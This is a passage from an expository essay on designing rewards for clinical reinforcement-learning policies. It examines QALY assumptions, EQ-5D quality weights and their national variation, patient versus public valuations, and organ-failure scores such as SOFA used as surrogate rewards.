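Spencer tested additivity without relying on a discount rate by asking 29 people to choose between two lotteries. The first offered an even chance of the best or worst health throughout, and the second an even chance of best-then-worst or worst-then-best. Both give the same chance of good health in each period, so they have equal value under an additive model at any discount rate. One person was indifferent, 13 preferred the first lottery and 15 preferred the second. Tsuchiya and Dolan note that such an even split could be noise.

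For severe health states, some people have a *maximal endurable time*, after which they would rather die than go on. Sutherland and colleagues interviewed 20 health professionals about seven states, and up to 75% had such a limit for the worst states. A constant quality weight cannot represent this preference, because a positive weight implies that more time in the state is always better, and a negative weight implies that death is better from the first day.

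Stalmeier and colleagues found something similar among 86 female students, of whom 58% preferred 25 years with metastatic breast cancer to 50. But when asked how many healthy years each period was worth, 74% of the students who preferred 25 years gave the shorter period a lower value, contradicting their choice. They may have been scaling their answers to the number of years in the question. If so, some of the evidence for constant proportional trade-off is also suspect, because people who scale their answers this way would appear to satisfy it whatever their preferences.

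The other evidence on proportionality is more favourable to QALYs, at least on average. More than 500 gallstone patients gave similar average answers for health states lasting 12 months and 12 years. But in a study of 246 members of the public and 29 dialysis patients, people valued a state less the longer it lasted. Bala and colleagues interviewed 114 older people, and only about a quarter accepted the same risks over one year as over twenty.

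Tsuchiya and Dolan conclude that the assumptions often fail for individuals but hold much better for averages, since many of the deviations go in opposite directions. This is more reassuring for a health agency choosing one drug for a whole population than for a policy that treats patients one at a time. If some patients want the bad years over with first and others want to postpone them, a policy based on the average matches neither group's preferences.

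Risk aversion does not cancel out in this way. Attema, Brouwer and L'haridon (2013), in *Prospect theory in the health domain*, asked 80 students to imagine that they had 30 healthy years left and could take a drug with an even chance of adding a larger or smaller number of years. They then looked for the certain gain each student found equally good. Among the 73 students they analysed, 54.8% of answers were risk averse and only 7.0% risk seeking, with the rest close to neutral. The median student would accept an even chance of gaining 8.5 years or losing some only if the possible loss was no more than about four years.

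It is less clear whether a policy should copy this caution. Attema and colleagues also fitted a model in which people distort probabilities, and found that students treated an even chance of the better outcome as if it were about 46%. In this model, the value of additional years was nearly linear, although the value of lost years was still curved. A designer who regards the distortion as a mistake could reasonably ignore it. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) give another reason to doubt measured attitudes: surgery became more attractive relative to radiotherapy when they described outcomes as chances of living instead of chances of dying.

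Bowling and colleagues respond to such findings by arguing that a person's goals are distinct from her behaviour in pursuing them. This is convincing when a patient changes her mind because of the wording, but much less convincing for a patient who understands the odds and still wants to be alive for her daughter's wedding next year.

### Adding history to the state

A designer can repair many violations without leaving reinforcement learning. Bowling and colleagues show that if the four standard axioms hold, there is always a reward that represents the preference, provided it can depend on the whole history. The reward for a step is the amount by which that step raises the value of the history so far:

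*r*(*step*; *history*) = *u*(*history* + *step*) − *u*(*history*)

For a patient with a maximal endurable time, the state could include how many years she has spent in severe pain. The reward could then be 0.2 a year for the first five of those years and −0.1 a year after that (both numbers are invented). A policy trained on this reward would learn to prolong her life at first, but not indefinitely.

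Tracking a patient's full history is difficult because there are so many possible histories. A model with eight health states and yearly reviews has 8¹⁰, or about a billion, after ten years. Tracking only the current state and the number of years spent in it, capped at ten, reduces this to 80 combinations, but the designer has to know in advance that duration is what matters. Each combination also needs its own quality weight and enough recorded patients to learn from. Health economists met the same difficulty with *healthy-years equivalents*, which Mehrez and Gafni proposed as a replacement for QALYs. Respondents value an entire course of health at once, so the method doesn't need to assume additivity, but Tsuchiya and Dolan consider it virtually impossible to obtain values for every possible course.

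### Making later years count for less

Another repair is to value length of life with a concave function, so that each additional year adds less than the one before. If *T* years in full health are worth √*T*, five certain years are worth 2.24 and the gamble is worth only 0.5 × √11, or 1.66. The gamble would be preferred only if its good outcome were longer than twenty years.

The reward is 1 for the first year, 0.41 for the second, 0.32 for the third and so on. The state must therefore include a clock, and someone has to decide when it starts. Suppose the clock began at diagnosis and the patient faces the same gamble fifteen years later. The safe option now adds √20 − √15, or 0.60, and the gamble adds 0.5 × (√26 − √15), or 0.61. The policy switches to the gamble even though the patient's options have not changed.

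An exponential curve avoids this problem, and Attema and colleagues used one. It implies discounting future years at a constant rate, so the designer doesn't have to track elapsed time, but a single number again has to represent both impatience and fear of early death. Estimating a more flexible curve takes a lot of data. *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality* describes an attempt in which 5,367 respondents each compared 30 to 40 pairs of outcomes. The right curve may also depend on what is at stake, since *An elicitation of utility for quality of life under prospect theory* (Attema, Brouwer and colleagues, 2016) reports concave values for both gains and losses in quality of life.

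### Protecting the lower tail

A designer can also leave the value of each year unchanged and use a *quantile* method, which maximises the outcome at a chosen point in the distribution instead of the average. With the tenth percentile as the target, a policy is trained to maximise the outcome that 90% of patients exceed. The tenth percentile of the gamble is zero years, so the policy takes the five certain years.

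| Objective | Five certain years | Even chance of 11 years or death | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no discounting | 5.00 | 5.50 | Gamble |
| Average, 3% a year | 4.72 | 4.77 | Gamble |
| Average, 3.5% a year | 4.67 | 4.66 | Certain years |
| Average of √*T* | 2.24 | 1.66 | Certain years |
| Tenth percentile | 5 | 0 | Certain years |
| 75th percentile | 5 | 11 | Gamble |

*Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Lei and Qu, 2026) presents a method of this kind for patients who receive two treatments in succession. The method reweights recorded patients, as off-policy evaluation does, and adjusts the treatment rule to raise the chosen percentile. It considers all the available treatments together, whereas earlier quantile methods handled only two options. One version also limits expected side effects, and another subtracts a penalty for them from the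 outcome.

In simulations with four treatments and 500 training patients, the method reached an average tenth-percentile outcome of 1.33, compared with 0.93 for the best adapted older method and 2.70 for the best possible rule. Lei and Qu also constructed a case where helping the average patient and protecting the lower tail require different treatments. In that case, the rule trained on the average had the best average outcome, but the rules trained on low percentiles did substantially better in the lower tail. They also applied the method to depression and sepsis records, and report better results in the targeted tail than earlier quantile methods.

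A percentile does not depend on how good or bad the outcomes on either side of it are, so a policy that maximises one can take large risks for small gains. Suppose a treatment gives a 91% chance of living five years and one month, and a 9% chance of immediate death. A policy that maximises the tenth percentile would choose it over five certain years, because the 9% chance of death falls just below that percentile. A policy that maximises average QALYs would choose the five certain years, since the treatment yields only 4.6 on average. The tenth-percentile policy can also be very cautious, choosing one certain year over an even chance of fifty years or immediate death.

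Quantile objectives also violate the independence axiom. Adding a 20% chance of immediate death to both options in the original gamble would make the tenth percentile zero for each, and the policy would no longer prefer the certain years. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals in general can violate independence, and this includes hard limits on expected side effects. No ordinary step reward can reproduce these objectives in every case, so designers who want them need special algorithms.

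A policy can estimate the whole distribution of outcomes without being risk-averse. Chen and Marrero estimate this distribution for blood-pressure treatment and warn that distributions with the same average can have very different risks, but their policy still picks the treatment with the highest expected QALYs.

Lei and Qu's percentile also describes a population, not one patient's possible futures. The people in the lowest tenth may be there because they were already very ill, and a rule may raise the tenth percentile by treating them better. That could be a good aim, but it is different from respecting an individual's fear of early death. The rule could still recommend risky surgery to a moderately ill patient who dreads it, as long as too few patients like her die to move the tenth percentile.

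## Where quality weights come from and what they miss

Even if patients' years could be added together, a policy trained on the total would rely on a second premise, that quality weights measure what matters to patients. Most of the weights in use come from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that a patient can complete in a couple of minutes, so the premise depends on what its five questions cover and how researchers convert the answers into a weight.

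### From five answers to one weight

The current adult version, the EQ-5D-5L, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. For each, the patient picks one of five levels, from no problems to extreme problems or being unable to do the activity. The answers, written as digits, give a health state, from 11111 (no problems) to 55555 (the worst possible). Someone in state 21214 has slight problems with walking and usual activities, none with self-care or pain, and severe anxiety or depression. There are 5⁵, or 3,125, states. An older version, the EQ-5D-3L, has three levels per question and 243 states.

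The patient's answers only describe her health. The weights come from separate interviews with members of the public, most of whom have never been in the states they value. Devlin and colleagues (2018), in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, interviewed 996 people in England, mainly using a method called *time trade-off*. The participant imagines living for ten years in a given state and then dying, and compares this with a shorter life in full health. A computer program varies the length of the healthy life until the two seem about equally good. If that happens at *t* years, the state's value is

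*V* = *t* / 10

so a person who finds six healthy years as good as ten years in state 21214 gives it 0.6. The calculation assumes the constant proportional trade-off discussed earlier, because the same 0.6 will later apply to a month or to thirty years.

Some states seem so bad that the participant would rather die at once. The program then adds ten years of full health to the start of both lives, which gives her more time to trade away, and the formula becomes *V* = (*t* − 10) / 10. If she is indifferent at five years, the value is −0.5. The lowest possible value is −1, when she has given up all the years she could trade. About 4% of the English answers were at this floor, and nobody asked those participants how much lower they would have gone.

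In a *standard gamble*, the participant instead chooses between living in the health state for certain and a treatment that brings full health with probability *p* and immediate death otherwise. The weight is the value of *p* at which she is indifferent between the two. Someone who would accept at most a 20% risk of death to cure her angina gives life with angina a weight of 0.8. People who fear gambles accept only a small risk of death, which pushes these weights up. In a time trade-off, people who care little about distant years give them up readily, which pushes the weights down. One person can therefore give the same state different weights under the two methods.

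*Discrete choice* tasks are easier. Devlin and colleagues showed each participant seven pairs of health states and asked which state in each pair was better. The answers show how much worse severe pain is than severe trouble walking, but because the questions don't mention death or duration, the answers can't place either problem on a scale where 0 means dead. Devlin and colleagues therefore combined these answers with those from the time trade-off tasks.

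Participants valued only 86 of the 3,125 states directly. A regression supplies the others by estimating a deduction, or *decrement*, for each level of each dimension:

weight = 1 − (mobility + self-care + usual activities + pain + anxiety decrements)

An additive model of quality weights needs 20 numbers, one for each of the four levels below "no problems" on each of five dimensions. It assumes that severe pain lowers the weight by the same amount whether or not the patient is depressed.

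Analysts have to make several decisions before fitting the regression. Devlin and colleagues excluded 84 people whose answers looked implausible, such as those who valued all ten of their states identically. Another 150 people valued more than one state at 0. Devlin and colleagues took this as reluctance to go below zero and allowed the model to treat the true values as lower. Such choices matter most for the most severe states.

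### One health state in two countries

The Dutch value set, published by Versteegh and colleagues in 2016, and the German one, published by Ludwig and colleagues in 2018, give state 21214 quite different weights:

| | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction for having any problem | 0.047 | none |
| Slight problems with mobility | 0.035 | 0.026 |
| Slight problems with usual activities | 0.039 | 0.036 |
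| Severe anxiety or depression | 0.356 | 0.244 |
| Weight | 0.523 | 0.694 |

In the earlier choice between five years at a weight of 0.80 (treatment A) and seven years at 0.55 (treatment B), B overtakes A once its weight passes 0.571, an increase of 0.021. With discounting at 3.5%, the threshold is 0.591, an increase of 0.041. The Dutch and German weights for state 21214 differ by 0.171, which is more than either increase.

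A new value set changes both treatments' weights, so a fair test must rescore both. Suppose A leaves the patient in state 21221, with the same slight problems plus slight pain, and B leaves her in 21214. The Dutch weights, 0.813 and 0.523, give 4.07 QALYs for A and 3.66 for B. The German weights, 0.881 and 0.694, give 4.41 and 4.86. A policy trained on Dutch weights would recommend A, and one trained on German weights would recommend B. Discounting at 3.5% changes neither recommendation.

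*In varietate concordia* (Pinheiro, Feldens and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 value sets from the European Union. Pain had the largest weight in nine countries, anxiety or depression in three (including the Netherlands), and mobility in Hungary. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in what people care about, and some may come from the interview protocol and the statistical model.

Differences between value sets often matter less when researchers compare two groups in a trial. Schouten, Frederix and colleagues (2026), in *Choice and impact of EQ-5D-5L value set*, rescored the answers from a trial of supervised exercise for people with metastatic breast cancer. The patients' average quality weight at the start was 0.808 on Dutch weights and 0.929 on Polish ones, but the exercise group did better under every value set, by an estimated 0.013 to 0.020 QALYs. The direction of the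 result also stayed the same across value sets in a second trial, which compared two kinds of dialysis.

That stability is reassuring for trials, but a policy has to choose between treatments that affect different dimensions, for patients in very different states of health. Schouten and colleagues found that the value sets diverge most for patients in poor health. When they scored all the breast cancer patients on German weights, the Dutch patients had the second-highest average of the six countries, but they had the lowest when each patient was scored on her own country's weights.

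### The United Kingdom's new weights

Until 2026, NICE relied on EQ-5D-3L weights from interviews in the early 1990s. It declined to use the English weights published in 2018 after independent reviewers criticised the interviews and the modelling behind them. That criticism is still disputed. Companies whose trials had used the five-level questionnaire had to use a statistical mapping to score the answers with the old weights.

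*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) replaced the old weights using time trade-off interviews with 1,200 adults across the four UK nations. Together, the participants valued 102 health states. Anxiety or depression and usual activities now count for relatively more than before. The value of the worst state changed little, from −0.594 to −0.567, whereas it was −0.285 under the 2018 English weights.

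NICE's consultation document, *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), argued that the new weights reflect what people want now and rest on better methods. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) note in *EQ-5D population norms for England* that NICE has required the new weights in its standard analyses for adults since 27 August 2026. Under the consultation proposals, companies would convert old three-level data to the new weights, and NICE would not reopen past decisions just because the weights had changed.

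The endpoints are similar, but the middle of the scale changed greatly. In *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) reran the economic models behind 39 NICE decisions. QALY gains rose by an average of 12.5% in the 17 decisions on cancer drugs, but fell by 37.5% in the 11 on non-cancer treatments that improve quality of life without extending life, such as those for migraine and psoriasis.

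The new weights are generally higher and closer together. Suppose a patient's untreated state rises from 0.50 to 0.62 and her treated state from 0.80 to 0.84 (invented figures). An extra year of life without symptom relief now counts for 0.62 instead of 0.50, but relieving her symptoms for a year counts for 0.22 instead of 0.30. A policy trained on the new weights would therefore favour survival over symptom relief more strongly, even though nobody intended that change.

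NICE accepts that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, and plans to rely on the flexibility its committees already have. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports that the pharmaceutical industry's trade body found the same pattern in 71 appraisals and warned that patients could lose some access to medicines that look less cost-effective on the new weights. A committee can make an exception for a migraine drug it thinks the weights undervalue, but a trained policy has no such discretion and keeps following the old weights until someone retrains it.

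The old weights also subtracted 0.269 once, on top of the ordinary decrements, if a patient had an extreme problem on any dimension. This deduction disappeared only when the patient had no extreme problems left. A policy trained on those weights would therefore have favoured patients with only one extreme problem, or treatments that relieved a patient's last extreme problem. The new UK weights have no such term.

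### Where the questionnaire registers change

An EQ-5D value set can only weigh problems that the five questions cover. In Devlin and colleagues' sample of 996 people, 474 reported no problems on any dimension, but only 69 rated their health at 100 out of 100. So at least 405 people who reported no problems still thought their health fell short in some way the questions missed. A policy rewarded with EQ-5D weights would gain nothing by improving those aspects of their health.

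A questionnaire is *responsive* if its score changes when the patient's condition does. Researchers often report responsiveness as an effect size, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the scores before treatment. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The EQ-5D responds well to hip replacement because the operation relieves pain and restores mobility, and the EQ-5D has questions about both. Among NHS patients, the average weight rises from about 0.35 before surgery to about 0.79 after it, an effect size well above 1.

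Payakachat, Ali and Tilford (2015), in *Can the EQ-5D Detect Meaningful Change?*, reviewed 145 studies of 56 conditions. They judged the EQ-5D responsive in 25 conditions, with small to large effects, and found mixed evidence in 27. It was not responsive in the other four: hearing impairment, schizophrenia, alcohol dependency and limb reconstruction. Most of this evidence comes from the three-level version. The five-level version leaves fewer people at the top of the scale, but the evidence that it is more responsive is mixed, according to Cheng and Li (2026) in *Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland*.

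A reward based on an insensitive questionnaire could undervalue treatment for hearing loss. Barton and colleagues (2004) measured patients before and after they received hearing aids. The average weight rose by about 0.01 on the EQ-5D and about 0.06 on the Health Utilities Index, which, unlike the EQ-5D, asks directly about hearing. If a designer subtracted 0.01 a year for the nuisance of wearing the aids, a policy trained on EQ-5D weights would gain almost no reward by recommending them.

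For vision, it is harder to say which questionnaire is right. Espallargues and colleagues (2005) studied 209 people with macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. The patients' average weight was 0.72 on the EQ-5D and 0.34 on the Health Utilities Index, which, unlike the EQ-5D, has a vision question. When the patients valued their own health in a time trade-off, the average was 0.64, somewhat below the EQ-5D weight and far above the Health Utilities Index weight.

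The EQ-5D has no question about memory or thinking, and in dementia the quality weight also depends on who fills in the form. People with dementia usually rate their own health higher than their carers rate it. The patient may not notice what she has lost, or the carer may be describing his own distress. As the disease progresses, the carer often has to take over the form, and the recorded weight can then drop even though the patient's health hasn't changed.

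Brazier and colleagues (2014) found that the EQ-5D performs acceptably in depression, which one of its questions covers, but that the evidence in schizophrenia and bipolar disorder is much less convincing. The people with mental health problems they interviewed talked about hope, belonging, control over their lives and how they saw themselves, and the EQ-5D has no separate question for any of these.

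Researchers have tried adding questions on hearing, vision and cognition to the EQ-5D. Each addition needs its own decrements, which requires another valuation study. The extra study might be worthwhile for a policy that treats a single condition, though a hip surgery policy could use the questionnaire as it stands.

### Patients and the public disagree

In one respect, the interviews suit a clinical policy better than they suit NICE, whose problem is how a health service should divide its money. In *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, the research organisation OHE points out that participants imagine the health state as their own and are not asked how to divide that money. A doctor treating one patient wants to know how bad a state is for the person in it.

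But people living in a health state often rate it higher than people who imagine it. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2003), in *Whose Quality of Life?*, give the example of kidney dialysis, which the public valued at 0.39 and patients at 0.56. The gap does not always appear, and meta-analyses disagree about its average size, but it can change treatment decisions. Five more years on dialysis are worth 1.95 QALYs on the public's weight and 2.8 on the patients'. Replacing a year of dialysis with a year in full health gains 0.61 QALYs on the public's weight and 0.44 on the patients'. Using public weights therefore places more value on preventing kidney failure, and less on prolonging life after it, than using patients' weights.

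One explanation is that the public is mistaken, because people who imagine dialysis think about the needle and the machine and forget that patients spend most of the week elsewhere. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) prompted 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people to record their mood at random moments for a week. The two groups reported similar moods, but healthy people predicted that life on dialysis would be far more miserable. If this mistake explains the gap between the public's weights and patients' weights, patients' weights are better evidence.

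The other reading is that patients have adapted, and that adaptation can hide a real loss. Some adaptation is plainly good, as when a blind man learns to get around his city. But a woman who reports a good life after giving up the piano may have lowered her standards, and she might still give up a great deal to regain the use of her hands. Smith and colleagues (2006) found something like this among people with colostomies, who pass waste through an opening in the abdomen. Former patients, whose colostomies had been reversed, would have given up more of their lives to avoid having one than current patients would. Ignorance cannot easily explain the former patients' answers, because they had lived with a colostomy, though they may remember it as worse than it was.

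Each reading probably explains part of the gap. A designer could reasonably use patients' weights when the patient already has the condition, because that patient will live with the result as someone who has adapted to the condition. The case for public weights is stronger when the treatment might prevent the condition, but a policy that used both would value a year in the same health state differently depending on how the patient came to be in it. Sweden's pharmaceutical benefits agency prefers weights from people who have the condition, so the QALY does not require public weights.

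### Health and the rest of a patient's life

Even perfect health weights would leave out other things that treatment affects. Fried and colleagues (2002) asked 226 seriously ill older people whether they would accept treatments with different burdens and outcomes. When a low-burden treatment would restore their current health, 98.7% wanted it. If the same result required a long hospital stay and invasive procedures, 11.2% refused. If the low-burden treatment would leave them with severe physical disability, 74.4% refused it, and 88.8% refused it if they would have severe cognitive impairment.

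Some of this concerns health, but the refusals under heavy treatment cannot, since the final state of health was the same. EQ-5D answers only partly reflect the burden of treatment. Dialysis typically takes three sessions a week of about four hours each, or more than 600 hours a year. The questionnaire asks about health "today", so the answers may depend on whether the patient completes it on a treatment day. A patient who can wash and dress herself also counts as independent on the questionnaire, even if she has to move away from her family to be near a clinic.

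The philosopher John Broome argued in *Measuring the Burden of Disease by Aggregating Well-Being* (2002) that the problem goes beyond missing questions, because how bad an illness is for someone depends on the rest of her life. Losing the use of a hand is worse for a violinist than for a singer, and being unable to walk is worse in a town full of steps. Health therefore makes no fixed contribution to welfare that a table could list, and an average weight for the loss of a hand's use would misstate the harm to both the violinist and the singer.

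The philosopher Daniel Hausman doubts in *Valuing Health* (2015) that survey preferences are good evidence of welfare, because respondents know little about most of the health states and have little time to think about them. He thinks a public health system should value health by the suffering it relieves and the activities it makes possible, and leave its private value to each person. This approach suits an agency that must justify its spending to everyone, but it gives less guidance to a doctor whose patient asks what would be best for her.

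One reply is that a clinical system should aim only at health. Hospitals have medical expertise but know little about other parts of patients' lives, such as their marriages, and patients have not asked a computer to judge whether their lives have meaning. A reward based on welfare could also be cruel. If loneliness lowered the value of a year of life, the policy would be rewarded less for keeping lonely people alive. On this view, the policy should identify the best treatment for the patient's health, and the patient should decide whether to accept it.

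This reply is persuasive for family and meaning, but it requires a patient who can decide. A patient can turn down a hip replacement because her husband needs her at home this winter, but a sedated woman with sepsis cannot review her fluids every four hours. The reply is also weaker for the burden of treatment, which the hospital imposes and can often measure in hours, needles and nights away from home. A designer can subtract that burden from the reward without judging anyone's private life. QALYs also do not strictly measure health alone. The EQ-5D's "usual activities" include family and leisure, and a participant who gives up four years to escape severe depression is presumably thinking about what it would do to her life.

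### Hospital records rarely contain the weights

A learning system needs a quality weight for every state its patients pass through, but hospitals seldom measure one. Intensive-care records contain blood pressure and creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, but a sedated patient cannot fill in a quality-of-life questionnaire. Designers therefore take average weights from published studies, as Mason did for strokes and heart events, or fit a *mapping*, a regression that predicts the weight from recorded data.

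Even with a flawless value set, a mapping predicts an average, so patients with the same recorded data get the same weight. Suppose a designer maps the modified Rankin Scale to quality weights and gives every stroke patient at level 3 a weight of 0.55 (an invented figure). Only some of those patients are in constant pain. A drug that relieves the pain without moving anyone to another level does not increase the reward, so the policy cannot learn to prescribe it.

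Mappings can also reverse the direction of a change. Mumford, Candlish and colleagues, in *Transition-level utility implications of the 2026 UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, checked NICE's former mapping on all 12,500 ways a patient can get worse by one level on one dimension. The mapped weight rose in 11.4% of them. A policy trained on the mapped weights would be rewarded for making those patients worse, although such errors may largely cancel when an economist averages over a trial. The new UK weights, applied directly to EQ-5D-5L answers, produced no reversals. For 70.5% of health states, the two methods differed by more than 0.05, which is more than B needed to overtake A. A designer who pools older records with newer ones has to score them all the same way, or a change of method may look like an effect of treatment in the training data.

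Where hospitals do collect questionnaires, some patients do not return them. In Schouten and colleagues' two trials, 10.7% and 23.9% of the EQ-5D data were missing. They filled the gaps by *multiple imputation*, which predicts each missing answer from the patient's other data several times, here 20, to show how uncertain the predictions are. With the gaps filled, the breast cancer and dialysis data at nine months showed a smaller share of patients with no problems than the returned questionnaires had, which suggests that those who did not answer were in worse health. A policy trained only on returned questionnaires would overestimate quality of life, most of all after treatments that leave people too ill to reply.

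Routine care data have more gaps than trial data and less information to fill them with. Imputation also assumes that patients who did not answer resemble patients with similar records who did, and the records cannot confirm this. A designer can at least train the policy on several imputed versions of the data and see whether its recommendations change. If the choice between A and B changes between versions, the data do not contain enough information about quality of life to settle it.

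## Organ-failure scores and other short-term stand-ins

Because hospital records rarely include quality weights, most clinical policies learn from survival at the end of a stay or from a few physiological measures taken during it, as *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* points out. These rewards leave out pain, disability and most of life after discharge. They might be good enough for intensive care, where survival is the first priority, if treatments that improve the scores also save lives.

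### Four rewards written out

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm*, trained a sepsis policy that picks a fluid rate and a vasopressor dose every four hours. The reward depends on the patient's SOFA score and on lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen:

*r* = −0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

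The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so a change in lactate can't add or subtract more than 2 points. The formula also subtracts 0.025 if the SOFA score is above zero and hasn't changed. At the end, survival adds 15 points and death subtracts 15. Raghu and colleagues had used the same formula in 2017.

If a patient's SOFA score falls from 11 to 9 and her lactate from 4 to 3 millimoles per litre, the reward is 0.25 for the SOFA change plus 1.52 for the lactate change, or 1.77. The one-unit fall in lactate therefore adds about as much reward as a twelve-point fall in SOFA score would.

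*Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) gives survival much more weight. Its policy chooses a temperature range and a blood pressure range every two hours. The reward for each step is −0.3 times the change in SOFA, and the final reward is +50 if the patient is alive at 28 days and −50 if not. Going from the worst possible SOFA score to a perfect one would earn only 7.2 points before discounting, compared with the 100-point gap between survival and death. In Lin and colleagues' formula that gap is 30 points, so a few good lactate readings can make up a sizeable part of the return.

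In *Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning* (Melehy, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the reward follows the liver-disease score MELD. Each time a patient on the waiting list has a new MELD score, the policy can transplant the liver on offer, keep the patient waiting or take the patient off the list. Waiting earns

*r* = (MELD now − next MELD) × min(next MELD, 24) / 24

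where min means the smaller of the two numbers and 24 was the median score. Turning down a liver earns an extra point if it later failed in someone else, and 0.25 if every hospital discarded it. A successful transplant earns 1 point, as does removal from the list after recovery. Removal because of death or severe decline costs 1 point. A transplant that fails within a year costs 4, because the patient suffers and somebody else has lost the chance of that liver.

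Oddly, these weights can make a change in MELD count for more than a transplant or a death. As the formula stands, a fall in MELD from 20 to 15 during the wait adds 3.1 points, three times the reward for a successful transplant. A rise from 20 to 30 subtracts 10 points, ten times the penalty for dying on the list. On patients held back for testing, the policy avoided 73% of the pairings that had ended in graft failure and still recommended transplants for 93% of the patients whose transplants had succeeded. But it recommended 6,927 transplants, compared with the 5,334 that surgeons had performed, partly because the same liver could go to more than one patient.

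Ventilator-free days can also serve as a reward, given either as a total on day 28 or as one point for each day off the ventilator. If a patient comes off the ventilator on day 10 and dies on day 20, her total has to be zero, so when she dies the daily version must subtract the ten points already given. The state therefore has to include the points given so far, or the size of the penalty for a death can't be predicted from it. While testing medR, Xu and colleagues tried a published reward of this kind on their own ventilated patients, but replaced it because it gave too little feedback for efficient learning.

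### Death is rare, late and noisy

A designer who cares about survival can reward it directly, as the AI Clinician's designers did. But most intensive-care patients survive, so if survival is the only reward, about eleven in twelve end with the same one. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reports 270,108 deaths in 3.34 million intensive-care admissions, or 8.1%.

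The reward also comes too late to show which of the many decisions mattered, and luck makes the problem worse. Xu and colleagues point out that a robust patient may survive poor treatment, while a very sick one may die despite excellent treatment. With limited data, a learning system can attribute an outcome to a dose that had nothing to do with it.

Trial researchers have the same difficulties and often use the same solution. According to *The SOFA score*, a 2019 review, the European Medicines Agency accepts a change in organ-failure scores as an endpoint in exploratory sepsis trials.

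### Two kinds of surrogacy

When a trial uses SOFA in place of survival, SOFA is a surrogate endpoint, and it can be valid in two senses. *Individual-level surrogacy* means that patients with better scores tend to have better outcomes. *Trial-level surrogacy* means that treatments with a larger effect on the score also have a larger effect on the outcome. Training a policy on SOFA requires trial-level surrogacy, because the policy changes treatment to change the score.

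For their brain injury policy, Zhang and colleagues treated each patient's recorded temperature and blood pressure as if a doctor had chosen them. The policy selects temperatures between 36.56 and 36.83 °C almost four times as often as they appear in the records. But patients with milder injuries may keep a normal temperature without treatment. The policy may therefore have learned what a recovering patient looks like, which doesn't show whether cooling a feverish patient would save her.

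Zhang and colleagues also report survival rates of 88.0% for the policy and 81.1% for doctors. They got these figures by estimating each return and looking up how often recorded patients with that return had survived. *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) likewise derived a survival rate of 97.81% for its sepsis policy from the policy's return. This procedure uses the association between return and survival across patients to predict the effect of changing treatment. The estimated returns in the brain injury study were also close, at 29.0 for the policy and 27.1 for doctors, and the policy's return was within the 95% confidence interval for the doctors' return (24.6 to 29.6).

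SOFA has good individual-level evidence as a predictor of death. If one patient who died in intensive care and one who survived are picked at random, the chance that the patient who died had the higher first-day score is about 77% with the original SOFA and 79% with SOFA-2, the 2025 revision. *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* reports that a patient's average score over the stay predicts death within 30 days better than the peak score does. This is evidence about which patients die, not about whether lowering the score prevents death, so it doesn't by itself justify rewarding a policy for each day's score.

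### What 87 trials show about SOFA

De Grooth, Geenen and colleagues (2017), in *SOFA and mortality endpoints in randomized controlled trials*, tested trial-level surrogacy directly. They collected 87 randomised trials that reported both SOFA and deaths, and fitted a line through the treatment effects, with one point for each trial:

log odds ratio for death = *a* + *b* × (difference in SOFA between the groups) + error

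They measured the difference in SOFA in standard deviations. If SOFA were a good surrogate, the slope *b* would be clearly positive and the points would lie close to the line. The results depended on how the trials had used the score:

| SOFA measure | Trials | Slope *b* (95% interval) | Share of effect on deaths explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 87 | 0.49 (0.17 to 0.82) | 9% |
| Score on a fixed day | 58 | 0.35 (−0.04 to 0.75) | 3% |
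| Change from the starting score | 25 | 0.70 (0.26 to 1.14) | 32% |

In many of the trials that used the SOFA score on a fixed day, a better score came with more deaths, or a worse score with fewer. The association between the score and deaths was weaker still when de Grooth and colleagues kept only the largest or the best-designed trials.

The result for change in SOFA is more encouraging, and it is the relevant one for Zhang and colleagues' reward because, without discounting, their step rewards add up to −0.3 times the total change in SOFA over the recorded period. The unexplained 68% does not prove that change in SOFA is a poor surrogate, since half of all the trials had 64 patients or fewer and the scatter around the line for change in SOFA was no wider than chance would produce. But a policy developer would be relying on 25 trials of treatments that nobody had selected by searching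 for the lowest possible SOFA score.

De Grooth and colleagues calculate that a trial needs only 110 patients per group to detect a one-point difference in the change in SOFA. They equate that difference with a doubling of the odds of death, which looks too high. The slope of 0.70 applies to one standard deviation, or 2.64 points, so one point corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.3. A trial that counted deaths instead would need nearly 1,200 patients per group to detect an effect of that size, at the typical death rate of 28%. Using SOFA therefore reduces the required sample size by more than they suggest, although a one-point improvement implies a smaller reduction in the odds of death.

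Researchers also have to decide how to score patients who die. If they record nothing after death, the average SOFA score improves in whichever group loses more of its sickest patients early. De Grooth and colleagues suggest giving patients who die either the maximum score of 24 or their last recorded score. Reward designers need a similar rule, because if a reward only subtracted points for high SOFA scores, death would end the subtractions, and a policy could earn a higher total reward by letting a very sick patient die early.

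### Better numbers and more deaths

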